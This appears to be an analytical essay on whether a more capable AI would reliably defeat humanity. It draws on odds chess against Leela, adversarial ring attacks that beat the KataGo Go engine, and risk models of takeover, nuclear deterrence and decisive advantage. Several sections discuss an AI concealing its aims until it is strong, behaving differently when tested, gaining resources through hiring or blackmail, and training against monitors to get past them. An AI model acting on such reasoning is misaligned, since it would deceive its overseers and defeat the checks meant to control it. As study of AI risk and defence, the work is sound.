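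In March 2026 the team offered $300 to the first titled player with a rating above 2500 on Lichess's scale for fast games who could outscore Leela over 30 consecutive games. Leela started each game without its queen, and the human started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 or so games, after which the organisers gave the humans one more second per move. Several grandmasters still failed. The only winner was Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest players at fast chess, and he lost more games than he won on his first day. The next best player lost 32–25. Xiong said that many earlier games against the queen-odds bot had helped him, so the human side improves with practice too.

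The team then opened a challenge at two-knight odds and expected that only a player of about Xiong's standard would win it.

Records of ordinary online games are less reliable than these events. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* analyses a large set of them and concludes that they probably overstate the bots' strength. People who start winning get bored and move to a smaller handicap, while people who keep losing carry on. Many players also copy Leela's quick pace and so play worse than they would against a person.

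### Time to think

The bots perform much better in fast games. Since February 2025 Leela had won 39, drawn 11 and lost 9 of its fast games at rook odds against grandmasters in the world's top 50, a performance rating of about 2909. Its rating in Jerusalem was 2321, and Leela Chess Zero attributes the gap of about 600 points to thinking time. Some of the gap may come from the opponents instead. Leela's search models the human as strong enough to play evenly at that handicap, so it readily accepts early draws that weaker players are glad to take. Against the titled players in Jerusalem its performance rating was 2417, about 490 points below its rating in the fast games.

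Extra time helps the weaker player more, because Leela already finds good moves in a second, whereas a human with a few more minutes can catch the error that would have lost the game. In one-minute games that Leela started without its queen, it won 338, drew 50 and lost 58 against players with Lichess ratings over 3000 for games of that length.

Critics find the results from fast games unimpressive. Whittington (2026) wrote in *Queen for Knight challenge* that it is too easy to make "dumb errors" at that speed, and asked for games of half an hour or more. Kaufman agreed that the bot's rating would fall by several hundred points in long games, but said that few titled players would play them for a modest prize. He also accepted that at full queen odds Leela usually needs its opponent to make a fairly obvious blunder in order to win.

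The match against Joel Benjamin supports the critics. Benjamin had an hour per game and beat Leela, which started without a knight, by two wins to one with five draws. By contrast, an international master (the title just below grandmaster) lost 169 of his last 177 games at knight odds, most of them fast (Blass, 2025, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*). Benjamin was 60 and rated 2473. Leela's rating with all its pieces is above 3,600, according to the VnExpress news report *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, so its expected score from a level start would be over 99%. The missing knight and the slow clock together cut that to 44%. Benjamin also accepted draws in several games where he was ahead, so the score may understate how well he did.

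It isn't obvious which of these speeds a real conflict would resemble. Governments can think for months, which no chess player can. But chess players take turns, so Leela has to wait while a human thinks. An AI in a real conflict wouldn't have to wait while a cabinet met. If it thinks and acts faster than people, the humans would be playing something closer to a one-minute game, except where the AI has to wait for a factory, a shipment or an experiment.

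### How much a piece is worth

The value of a handicap in rating points depends on how strong the weaker player is. In a passage that titotal quotes, Kaufman estimates that a knight is worth around 1,000 points when the weaker player is about as good as an international master. When he was rated about 2400, he used to break even at knight odds with students rated around 1800, which makes the knight worth 600 points to them. For an average eight-year-old it might be worth 50, because a beginner soon loses the extra knight.

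This is why titotal's father could beat him without a queen when titotal was a child, but Stockfish can't now. If the same holds outside chess, humanity's lead in resources helps only as far as people can use them, and they may be less able to do so in an unfamiliar kind of conflict.

The traditional point values are also misleading. From the handicap results, Kaufman values a knight at 3, a bishop at 3.5, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8 at the start of the game. This makes two bishops worth three points more than a rook, instead of the usual one, which fits titotal's record of 50% at two-bishop odds and 2% at rook odds. Grandmasters can misjudge handicaps too. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura lost 14–2 at knight odds, expected rook odds to help more than they did, and was surprised to lose again.

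Someone who knows the capability gap, the handicap, how much time each side has and how the engine was trained can forecast these games fairly well. Kaufman now expects slow games to be even when the human is rated about 2400 at rook odds, or about 2600 at knight odds. But he could only make these estimates after the bots had played about a million games. He says that a decade earlier, nobody would have taken seriously the idea of giving a grandmaster queen odds.

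### A weakness that people can seldom reach

Benjamin won his first two games by locking the position behind symmetrical pawns, a structure that engines have had difficulty with for years, as VnExpress explains. He couldn't reach such a position in the next two games and drew both.

The extreme case is a fortress, a position in which the side with fewer pieces can stop the other side from breaking through. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives an example in which White has extra rooks, but Black can draw just by moving his king back and forth. A beginner can see that the position is a draw. Leela misjudges it, and so does Stockfish, which rates White as clearly winning until its search gets close to the fifty-move rule, under which a game is drawn after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

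A commenter thought the flaw would be easy to fix and that the fix would weaken the engine only slightly. Changes to Stockfish are tested in games between versions of the program, and fortresses are so rare that detecting them hasn't been worth the extra complexity. The essay suggests that the problem may be deeper, because people can also solve some composed puzzles with hundreds of forced moves, while the engine fails because there are too many side branches.

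The essay concludes that since Stockfish still easily beats everyone, an AI could win a fight for control of the future without being better than us at everything. That seems right, as long as the weaker side can't steer the contest towards the AI's weakness. Benjamin did this twice, with an extra knight and an hour to think. Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, had the same extra knight but only three-minute games, and lost 8.5–0.5, as Kaufman reported in his discussion with Blass. Closed positions can also help the engine. In the queen-for-knight games, Leela often blocked the board so that its opponents couldn't use their extra material without giving some of it back.

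### What would count as pieces?

In a real conflict, the pieces might be soldiers, factories, money, computer chips, electricity and legal authority. Nobody knows how much of these would equal a queen. According to titotal, having 30% more people would be worth far less than a queen, because outnumbered generals have often won. He adds that secrets, new technology and betrayal would favour the more intelligent side. But an AI that people caught early might face all the world's armies while still depending on humans for its servers and power. He writes that it would be somewhat hard for an AI to outthink a missile aimed at its servers.

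One reader replied that the AI might be the one to launch the missile, leaving people no time to think. The reader also considered the AI's knowledge of almost everything humans have written a huge resource.

Chess pieces also never change sides, whereas in shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, a captured piece joins the side that captured it. Real resources are more like shogi pieces, and they can change sides without a fight. An AI could earn money, rent servers, hire people who don't know who employs them, or blackmail an official. Leela can win material back too, but only by capturing its opponent's pieces or promoting a pawn, and the opponent sees every move.

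This is a reason not to judge the contest by counting resources once at the start, but an AI's handicap could also be worse than any in odds chess. Leela's opponents can't unplug it when they are losing, but if an AI runs on somebody else's computers, their owner could shut it down in a single step.

The side with more resources would also have reason to simplify the conflict, as titotal did by trading pieces. Kaufman advises the side that is behind to avoid even trades, because it is better to be down 9 to 8 than 5 to 4, and Leela avoids them for this reason. For governments, simplifying might mean shutting down data centres wholesale, even though this would damage their own hospitals and banks. That could work, but they would have to know they were in a conflict and judge it serious enough to justify the damage.

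### Hiding until the handicap is gone

Another reader of titotal's post rejected his condition that people catch the AI early. The reader argued that a malevolent AI wouldn't announce itself when it was weakest, and that detecting deceit is itself "a battle of brains". People would learn of the fight only after the AI had made sure it would win.

In this argument, the AI recognises that it would lose an open conflict now, so it behaves as its owners want. Because it is useful, they give it more computers, money and access. It turns against them only when it no longer needs them. Such an AI never has to win from a position comparable to being a queen down, so even a perfect measurement of how well Leela plays at a handicap would not rebut the argument.

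The argument requires the AI to stay hidden for as long as the handicap lasts. Chess provides no evidence about whether it could, because both players see the whole board. Waiting is also risky for the AI, since its developer might replace it with a newer model or a rival AI might act first. A weaker system with similar aims might also try too early and fail, after which people would examine other systems much more closely. Concealment might still succeed, but confidence in the original forecast now depends on how well the AI can deceive people and how closely they are watching.

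Each of Leela's networks learned from at least 100,000 games at a handicap against imitations of human players, and an AI opposing humanity might lack comparable practice. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* quotes a list of disadvantages that an AI would face if it tried to get around its developers' safeguards. It would know less about the safeguards than the people testing them, it would have little chance to practise against them, and one failed attempt could leave it much worse off. The AI might make up for some of this with what it has learned about people from their writing, or by rehearsing against a simulation of its developers, but it would still have to get the timing right without having made a real attempt before.

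## Go programs that beat champions and lose to a simple trick

Leela's networks learned to exploit human mistakes by playing against imitations of people. In 2022, researchers used the same idea to train a weak program to exploit the mistakes of a very strong one.

The strong program was KataGo, a free Go engine that David Wu published in 2019 and that many professionals use as a practice partner. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the 2022 version becomes stronger than the best humans at about 128 search steps per move, where each step looks at roughly one more position. At 512 steps, the paper estimates that KataGo is over 600 rating points above the world's top-ranked player, who by the Elo formula should score about 3% against it.

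Ratings like these measure average-case strength, or how well a player does against the opponents it normally meets. Worst-case strength is how well it does against the opponent it handles worst. A weaker side that can choose how to fight can win if the stronger side's worst-case strength is low enough, even if its average is high.

### Practising against a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues trained their program, which they call the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo rather than by self-play. It learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could get that network's output for any position, but they didn't use its weights, the numbers that make it up.

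The adversary began by playing at random, which always loses to KataGo, so the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved. Its training took about a million games, compared with 57 million for KataGo, and 14% as much computing power.

An earlier adversary, trained with much less compute, exploited the way a game of Go ends. The game is over when both players pass. When KataGo played without search, the adversary left a few stray stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed while its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. Under the strict scoring rules that computer programs use, territory containing the stray stones did not count, and the adversary won 99.9% of its games.

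The researchers blocked the loophole by forbidding KataGo to pass while it could still affect the result, and the adversary then lost its next 1,000 games. The patch created a minor weakness, because it forced KataGo to keep moving in positions where any move would lose stones. A new adversary trained against the patched program found a far more serious weakness, which the unpatched KataGo also had.

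### A ring that looks safe

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player can capture a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

The adversary begins by placing a few stones that look lost. KataGo surrounds them with a connected ring of stones. Over the next hundred moves or more, the adversary builds a looser wall around the ring. KataGo could save the ring by connecting it to its other stones or capturing part of the wall, but it plays elsewhere. The adversary then closes the last gaps and captures the whole ring, which usually decides the game.

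In one game that the researchers analyse closely, KataGo could have saved its ring at any time before move 189, and a player with only a few months' experience might have found the right move. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game, and often does not show that it is losing until one move before the capture.

The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move. At 10 million steps, which would take a powerful home computer over an hour per move, it still won 72% of 50 games. More search helps KataGo, but slowly, probably because it relies on the same network to choose which lines to explore and judge the positions they reach. If the network treats the ring as safe, the search spends little effort on lines where KataGo loses the ring. The adversary also learned to set its trap further ahead when KataGo searched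 more. The researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost and gave KataGo a billion steps to find a saving move, but it chose a losing move in all five.

Wu has suggested that the network uses a local rule to evaluate whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large rings, which are very rare in normal play. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, adapted from a podcast interview, lists circular groups among the things Go programs still handle poorly.

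### Novices beat the program that beats KataGo

The adversary is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it playing both colours, and it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade, over more than 2,300 games on a public Go server. So novices beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. These results are non-transitive, so no set of ratings can describe them. By the Elo formula, the adversary's 97.3% score against KataGo means a lead of about 620 points. Adding KataGo's lead over the best human player would put the adversary more than 1,200 points above that player.

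The spinning-top picture of games suggests that such cycles should become less common as players get stronger, and Wang and colleagues present their result as a counterexample. Ratings still predict results well for most pairs of players, but the adversary was trained over a million games to beat one particular opponent, and ratings don't reliably predict results against an adversary trained that way.

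Game theorists measure this weakness as exploitability, which is how much more a player's most effective opponent scores against it than against a perfect player. No one can expect to score more than 50% against perfect play over games with alternating colours. An adversary scored 97.3% against KataGo, so KataGo's exploitability at that search setting is at least about 47 percentage points, out of a possible 50.

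People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, an expert Go player on the research team, learned it by studying the adversary's games and played without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the same public server, a version of KataGo that other people ran. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. With that lead, a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the trick to beat several more of the strongest Go programs.

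### Three defences

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions where the trick was already under way. Within about five months, a new KataGo network taking only 32 steps per move beat the original adversary in all 50 games. The researchers then trained the adversary further against the new network, and it won 47% of its games when the network took 4,096 steps per move.

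Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, a follow-up with several of the same researchers, tested three defences.

One was Wu's own, after he had increased the share of ring positions to a few tenths of a percent. A new attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 steps. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary, reports that this fell to 27% at 65,536 steps. The researchers also found a "gift attack" that didn't use a ring. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier position stopped it from taking one back. This attack won 91% of games at 512 steps but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

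Another defence was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat nearly all the earlier adversaries most of the time. The researchers then trained a new attacker that had never played against the intermediate versions, using less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the final KataGo. It won 81% of its games against that KataGo at 512 steps.

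The researchers' remaining defence was to train an engine on a transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Go programs known to be vulnerable most likely all used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board and so might misjudge a large ring. In a transformer, each part of the network can draw on the whole board at once. On their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers rate the new engine just short of superhuman at 32,768 steps, but it also lost to ring attacks.

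The table gives the main results. Each attacker had trained against the program it faced or a nearly identical one.

| Go program | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
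| After nine rounds, new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| After nine rounds, ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer engine | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The new attacker's 4% win rate at 4,096 steps is far below 97%, although another attacker, with about a quarter of the hardened program's computing power, still won 42% at 65,536 steps. During the arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to block them. Defenders can therefore block any attack they know about with relatively little computing power, but finding every attack takes a lot.

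A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* suggested that KataGo might almost understand rings, with a bug or two that more training could fix, or that there might always be another exploit, however many the developers removed. The 2024 results support the second, more worrying possibility, but not decisively. Apart from the gift attack, most of the reliable attacks were variations on the ring, so these may all come from one mistake that is very hard to train away.

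### KataGo since 2024

The latest published attacks date from 2024. As of September 2026, KataGo's news page reports larger networks and then, in August 2026, the first transformers in the main training run. The developers call these transformers stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. The page doesn't mention circular groups, and nobody seems to have published an attack on the new networks.

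Tseng and colleagues' experiment suggests that using a transformer doesn't remove the weakness by itself. But their engine was small and briefly trained, and the new ones come from a training run that has included ring positions since 2022. The project's published ratings also don't show whether the new engines have the weakness, because they come only from games between KataGo networks, none of which was trained specifically to beat another.

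### What the attackers had

Being much stronger on average doesn't make a player certain to win, even in a game with fixed rules and no luck. Whether humanity could use a similar trick against a superhuman AI depends on what the attackers needed.

The researchers had an opponent that never changed, and they could check what move it would make in any position. They could lose as often as they liked without penalty, and a computer could score every game. Ordinary play had not been enough to find the weaknesses. KataGo had been public for about three years by the time of the attack, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited either one.

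Using an exploit is much easier than finding it. Pelrine needed only the game records. The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go engines, without any training against them. Those rates are low, but the best humans almost never beat these programs. Someone who had put the engines' chance of winning at 99.9% would have underestimated the adversary's chance at least 35-fold.

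Most of these conditions might hold for humans while an AI is still under its developer's control. The developer can copy the model, freeze the copy and run it as often as it can afford to. It can also inspect the weights, which would give it an advantage over Wang and colleagues, who didn't inspect them.

It is less clear what the developer would learn. KataGo cannot tell a practice game from a real match, so the frozen copy played as it would in either. An AI that recognised tests might behave differently during them, and researchers would then find exploits only in the behaviour it chose to show. Unlimited practice would be much less useful against such an AI.

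An AI that learns during the conflict would be even harder to beat. The bot that Pelrine played didn't change between games, so the same trick kept working. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update during an attack, but they didn't test any. People can already do something similar, since a novice can learn to avoid the ring from a short explanation. If a superhuman AI could do the same, an exploit might work on it only once.

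A change in the opponent can break an exploit even if the change isn't an improvement. The attack that beat the 2022 KataGo mostly failed against a very early version of the program. Pelrine's analysis suggests that the early version didn't detect the trap either. It made a lot of unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save it.

A single decisive encounter is the worst case for humans, because they would need to have an exploit ready and it might still fail. The Go adversary lost 28% of its games against KataGo at 10 million steps. Against KataGo at 4,096 steps, it won almost no games for most of its training and began to win consistently only near the end. If the researchers had stopped earlier, they might have concluded that KataGo was safe at that setting.

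Believers in a predictable AI victory can fairly reply that KataGo isn't the kind of system they mean. It plays one game and can't reason about why it lost, whereas a system with general abilities might notice that an opponent was playing strangely and work out why. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But KataGo also scored far above humans, so high test scores aren't enough to support a forecast of AI victory. The forecaster also needs evidence that the AI has no weakness that people could find and use in time, and average results can't provide it.

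### Holes in human defences

The Go studies are also a warning about defences that people might rely on. A learning program discovered the ring trick, and people copied it. In a conflict, the side with more computing power and a better copy of its opponent would probably find weaknesses first, and that side could be the AI.

Many human defences are software, possibly including AI systems that monitor other AI systems, and an AI could copy this software and practise against it in private. A monitor that catches 99% of ordinary misbehaviour may do far worse against an opponent that has trained to get past it. Keeping the monitor secret might not prevent this, since Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could develop an attack on an open program and then use it on a closed one.

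People and institutions are harder to freeze and copy than Go programs, and they can respond to a warning. But an attacker may not need an exact copy, since imitations of human players were enough to train Leela.

The same evidence suggests that people could use weaker AI systems to defend themselves. The adversary was a beginner at Go and trained with a fraction of KataGo's computing power. A weak system that people trust might therefore find holes in a stronger one they don't trust. They would have to let the weak system practise against a copy of the stronger one while they still controlled that copy, and hope that the stronger system didn't change much afterwards.

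## How many ways an AI could win, and how many ways humans could stop it

A result is easier to forecast when the winner has many ways to win, because blocking one doesn't change the outcome. A chess engine that is a rook ahead might win by promoting a pawn, attacking the king or taking more pieces. Similarly, training KataGo against the ring trick didn't make it safe, since researchers found other ways to beat it.

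But such plans can share a bottleneck. In the chess fortress described earlier, every plan White tries has to break through the same barrier, so the game is a draw no matter how many plans White has.

### Ten routes at 10% each

EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* names the two cases. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough to cause a disaster, so the disaster is at least as likely as the most likely condition. In a conjunctive model, all the conditions must hold, so the disaster is at most as likely as the least likely condition. Real cases usually mix the two.

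Kaj Sotala has made the disjunctive argument about AI in most detail. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala 2016) describes four ways AIs could gain a decisive advantage over humans. In one, AIs gradually make up more of the economy, and people have more and more reason to hand control to them. The scenarios can also combine, since an AI that had slowly acquired a lot of power might then find a way to make itself far more powerful. A later book chapter by Sotala adds alternatives for how an AI becomes dangerous, how it gains the freedom to act, when it turns against people and how many AIs are involved. Showing that one takeover story depends on a string of unlikely details therefore doesn't rule out the others.

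Suppose an AI has ten independent routes to victory, each with a 10% chance of working whether or not the others fail. All ten fail with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the AI wins about 65% of the time. If humans completely block one route, the AI's chance falls only to about 61%.

Now suppose that all ten routes first require the same step, such as getting enough computing power, and that the AI manages this step 30% of the time. Its chance of winning is then 0.3 × 65%, or about 20%.

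| Routes, each at 10% | Independent | After a shared step that succeeds 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 5 | 41% | 12% |
| 10 | 65% | 20% |
| 20 | 88% | 26% |
| 44 | 99% | 30% |

The AI needs 44 independent routes to reach a 99% chance of winning, the figure the Elo formula gives Stockfish against Carlsen. If every route depends on the shared step, the AI's chance can't exceed 30%, however many routes it has.

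Uncertainty about the AI's strength can link the routes in the same way. Say there is a 20% chance that the AI is strong enough for each route to work half the time, and an 80% chance that it is too weak for any of them to work. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of ten works is only about 20%. Someone who was sure the AI was strong would put that chance at 99.9%. Having many routes therefore makes a forecaster much more confident only if she already has good reason to think the AI is strong.

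Counting scenarios can also exaggerate the number of routes to an AI takeover. Two options under each of five headings would make 32 scenarios, but each option would appear in 16 of them, so ruling out any one option would remove half the scenarios.

### Steps that many routes share

The best-known conjunctive treatment comes from Joseph Carlsmith, who was then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises:

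1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works.
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in ways that cause great damage.
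5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Multiplying his probabilities for the premises gives about 5%, an estimate he raised to over 10% in 2022. Small changes in the inputs can roughly double the result. Six premises at 61% each would give 5%, and six at 69% would give 11%.

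Carlsmith's 5% estimate is a poor guide to who would win a contest, because premises 1 to 4 are about whether a contest happens at all. Only premise 5 is about who wins, and Carlsmith doesn't think an AI victory at that stage is certain.

Multiplying the steps' separate probabilities can also make the total too low. If an AI needs four steps and each looks 70% likely by itself, the product is 24%. But an AI that had already completed three of them would probably be very capable, so its chance of completing the fourth should be higher. If the chances rise to 85%, 90% and 95% after the first step, the product is 51%. Carlsmith allows for this by judging each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Even so, the total can't be higher than the probability of the least likely step, so a forecaster who is 99% sure that the AI will win must be at least 99% sure that it will complete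 every step it can't avoid.

One such step may be getting computing power, which an AI needs to run more copies of itself, think faster and train better systems. Factories that make advanced chips cost billions of dollars, and only a handful of companies make the specialised hardware (Aguirre, 2025, *Keep the Future Human*). This step is easier for an AI that companies already run on thousands of machines for their customers.

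Physical production is another barrier. Carlsmith notes that developing new technology can take laboratories, workers and experiments, which people might notice. Automation would lower this barrier, since an AI could control an automated factory more easily than one that depends on human workers. Much more of the world's infrastructure may be automated by the time anyone builds systems like those he describes.

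An AI that people would try to stop also needs time before they discover it. It faces monitoring by companies, banks and governments, and the more it builds, the harder it is to hide. If it comes into the open, it has to survive people's response, which could include nuclear retaliation.

A gradual takeover might avoid the last two steps. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as an open takeover, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller, connected disruptions slowly push society past critical thresholds. Carlsmith also thinks an AI could gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services. Such an AI would have little to hide, and governments would have no attack to respond to. But a slow takeover gives people years to change course, so its outcome is harder to predict.

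### What a decisive advantage would take

Writers on AI strategy call a winning position a decisive strategic advantage, a term from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines it as enough superiority to achieve complete world domination. How much is enough depends on the opposition, so a technology that could have secured domination in the year 1000 might not do so today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, because the winner might have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones.

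In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale proposes a more testable version, asking whether an actor could stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and whether it would plausibly be willing to. The American nuclear lead shows why willingness matters. In the late 1940s and early 1950s, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Some senior officers wanted a preventive war against the Soviet Union, but Eisenhower objected that "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." The United States kept its lead for several years without turning it into world domination. An AI might not have the same scruples, although Carlsmith allows that a system might seek power and still be unwilling to harm people directly.

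*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a paper on a race between states to build superintelligence, gives two conditions for a decisive military advantage. The AI must bring a very rapid leap in military capability, and it must undermine nuclear deterrence. If progress were gradual, rivals could keep up with their own projects, and if they were losing, they would know early enough to steal the leader's work or attack its facilities. They could probably detect a large project from its energy use, supply chains and the movements of its researchers.

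By this standard, pimpale thinks the current way of building AI makes a decisive advantage less likely. When systems take months or years to train and improve, several projects would probably stay close in capability. The leading public models have similar scores on Epoch's index, which fits this view, though unreleased models may be further apart.

A balance between states wouldn't necessarily protect humanity from AI. If a country steals a dangerous system from its rival, the two countries are level again, but there are now two dangerous systems. A decisive strategic advantage would be enough for an AI to win, but Carlsmith argues that humans could also lose without any single AI dominating. Many AIs could compete with one another while people lost their influence, just as chimpanzees have no say in how the world is run even though no single human institution rules it.

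### Would nuclear retaliation survive?

Nuclear weapons weaken the link between being stronger and winning. Katzke and Futerman observe that the United States might eventually prevail in an all-out war with China, but it won't risk losing a major city to try. A forecaster therefore needs to judge whether a superhuman AI, or a state that controls one, could attack without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

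*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the standard logic as a formula. A first strike is worthwhile only if the value of winning is greater than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the other side's arsenal, D is the damage that the attacker suffers if it doesn't, and I is the cost of acting. If I is 1 and D is 100, winning must be worth 102 to justify the strike when π is 50%, about 12 when π is 90%, and 910 when π is 10%. The paper then assumes that nobody could retaliate effectively against a state with a controlled, human-level AI. The two sides of this debate disagree about that assumption.

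Believers in a decisive advantage expect π to be close to 1. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls their view the "dominance doctrine" and cites the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote that the advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. By contrast, the political scientist James Fearon argues that states could adopt countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

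Part of this disagreement is about speed. Construction of the US Navy's first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to warheads typically take ten years, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). If AI made science much faster, a rival might find ways around a deterrent more quickly than its owner could adapt it. Fearon's countermeasures would help only if states had them ready in time. But the attacker would also have to build what it designed, and it couldn't rehearse against the real arsenal. Given the scale of the possible retaliation, even a plan that worked nine times out of ten in simulations might be too risky.

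Besides weapons that survive, deterrence requires leaders who are able and willing to strike back, and damage that matters to the attacker, according to pimpale. An attacker has to break only one of these conditions to gain a decisive advantage. For an AI, the damage condition looks the easiest to break. Carlsmith notes that AI systems might lack the "return address" that mutually assured destruction needs, could keep backup copies, and might survive in conditions that people couldn't. If the damage D that an attacker expects falls from 100 to 10, a 50% chance of disarming the other side justifies a strike about as easily as a 90% chance did before. Governments might also have to bomb their own territory to hit an AI running there, which makes the threat harder to believe.

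But an AI that still relied on power stations, chip factories and repair crews would have a lot to lose in a nuclear war. Carlsmith points out that the world's infrastructure is built mainly for human use. So an AI probably couldn't ignore retaliation until it had secured its own physical production, and failing to do that would make retaliation harder to deal with.

Deterrence can also fail without any AI attacking. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that even the impression that a rival could find a country's nuclear forces would undermine deterrence. Rendall and colleagues add that states might then be quicker to shoot in a crisis, even if their fears were unjustified. A war that started this way could be a disaster for humanity, but it wouldn't show that an AI had won.

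### Counting the defenders' routes

The same contest can look disjunctive to one side, which needs only one of several things to go its way, and conjunctive to the other, which needs all of them. If an AI has ten independent routes to winning, humans have to block all ten. If every route needs the same four steps, humans only have to stop the AI at one of them.

Humans could try to stop a dangerous AI in several ways. Governments could track and cap the computing power used for AI, as Aguirre proposes, by exercising control through the small number of chip makers. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) favour an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. They also consider a world in which countries slow one another's progress by threatening sabotage, similar to the "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" that Dan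 Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025. If a dangerous system is already in use, people can shut it down, recall the product or pass new laws, with help from AI systems they trust. Other misaligned AIs might also get in its way.

If ten such options each had an independent 10% chance of stopping the AI, humans would succeed 65% of the time. But the defenders' options share steps too, since most require people to notice the danger and agree to act. If that happened only 30% of the time, humans would succeed about 20% of the time. Barnett and Scher say that the threat of sabotage is stable only while countries can see into one another's AI projects. They think this is probably easy today because advanced training needs many thousands of chips, but it might not stay easy.

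Some human plans also need many things to go right. Barnett and Scher list seven challenges that a US project to win the AI race would have to overcome, including keeping its lead, avoiding war, preventing loss of control and avoiding a power grab at home. If each had an independent 80% chance of going well, all seven would go well only about 21% of the time. This is one reason they prefer a halt, which would stop the contest from starting.

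Having many options helps the side that needs only one of them to work and can try again if it fails. An AI might get repeated attempts, either because copies survive or because developers keep building similar systems. If each of twenty independent attempts had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 64%. If people learned enough from every failure to halve the next attempt's chance of success, the overall chance would stay below 10% no matter how many attempts followed.

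People might not learn that quickly. Carlsmith expects early failures, which he calls warning shots, to alert people to the problem, but a fix might only train the next system to avoid detection. More capable systems would also be better at judging which attempts would fail, so the warnings could stop while the danger remained. He compares this with climate change, which scientists agreed on in the 1980s and governments still haven't solved.

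The options on each side also change over time. Capping chips or refusing to build a system works best before the system exists, and switching it off is easiest while it runs on its owner's machines. Once it has copied itself to an unknown number of computers, Carlsmith says, removing it might require shutting down the internet or destroying every computer in the world. The AI's options would grow as people gave it more work, money and machines to run. A forecast made before that happens should give humans better odds than one made afterwards, even if the AI is equally capable in both.

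## Chance, chaos and the number of decisive moves

A side with many routes to victory can still lose through bad luck. How much luck matters depends on how many encounters decide the contest and whether the result of one affects the next.

### Why a long series favours the stronger side

Ann wins 74% of her games against Bob, and they never draw, so by the Elo formula she is about 180 points ahead. Anyone who bets on her in a single game will lose about one time in four.

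In a best-of-five match she needs three wins. If no game affects another, and they play all five whatever the score, her chances of winning exactly three, four and five games add up to

10 × 0.74³ × 0.26² + 5 × 0.74⁴ × 0.26 + 0.74⁵ = 0.274 + 0.390 + 0.222 = 0.886

or about 89%. The 10 and the 5 count the orders in which the wins can come. The same sum for a best-of-21 match gives 99.1%, which equals Stockfish's expected score in one game against Carlsen.

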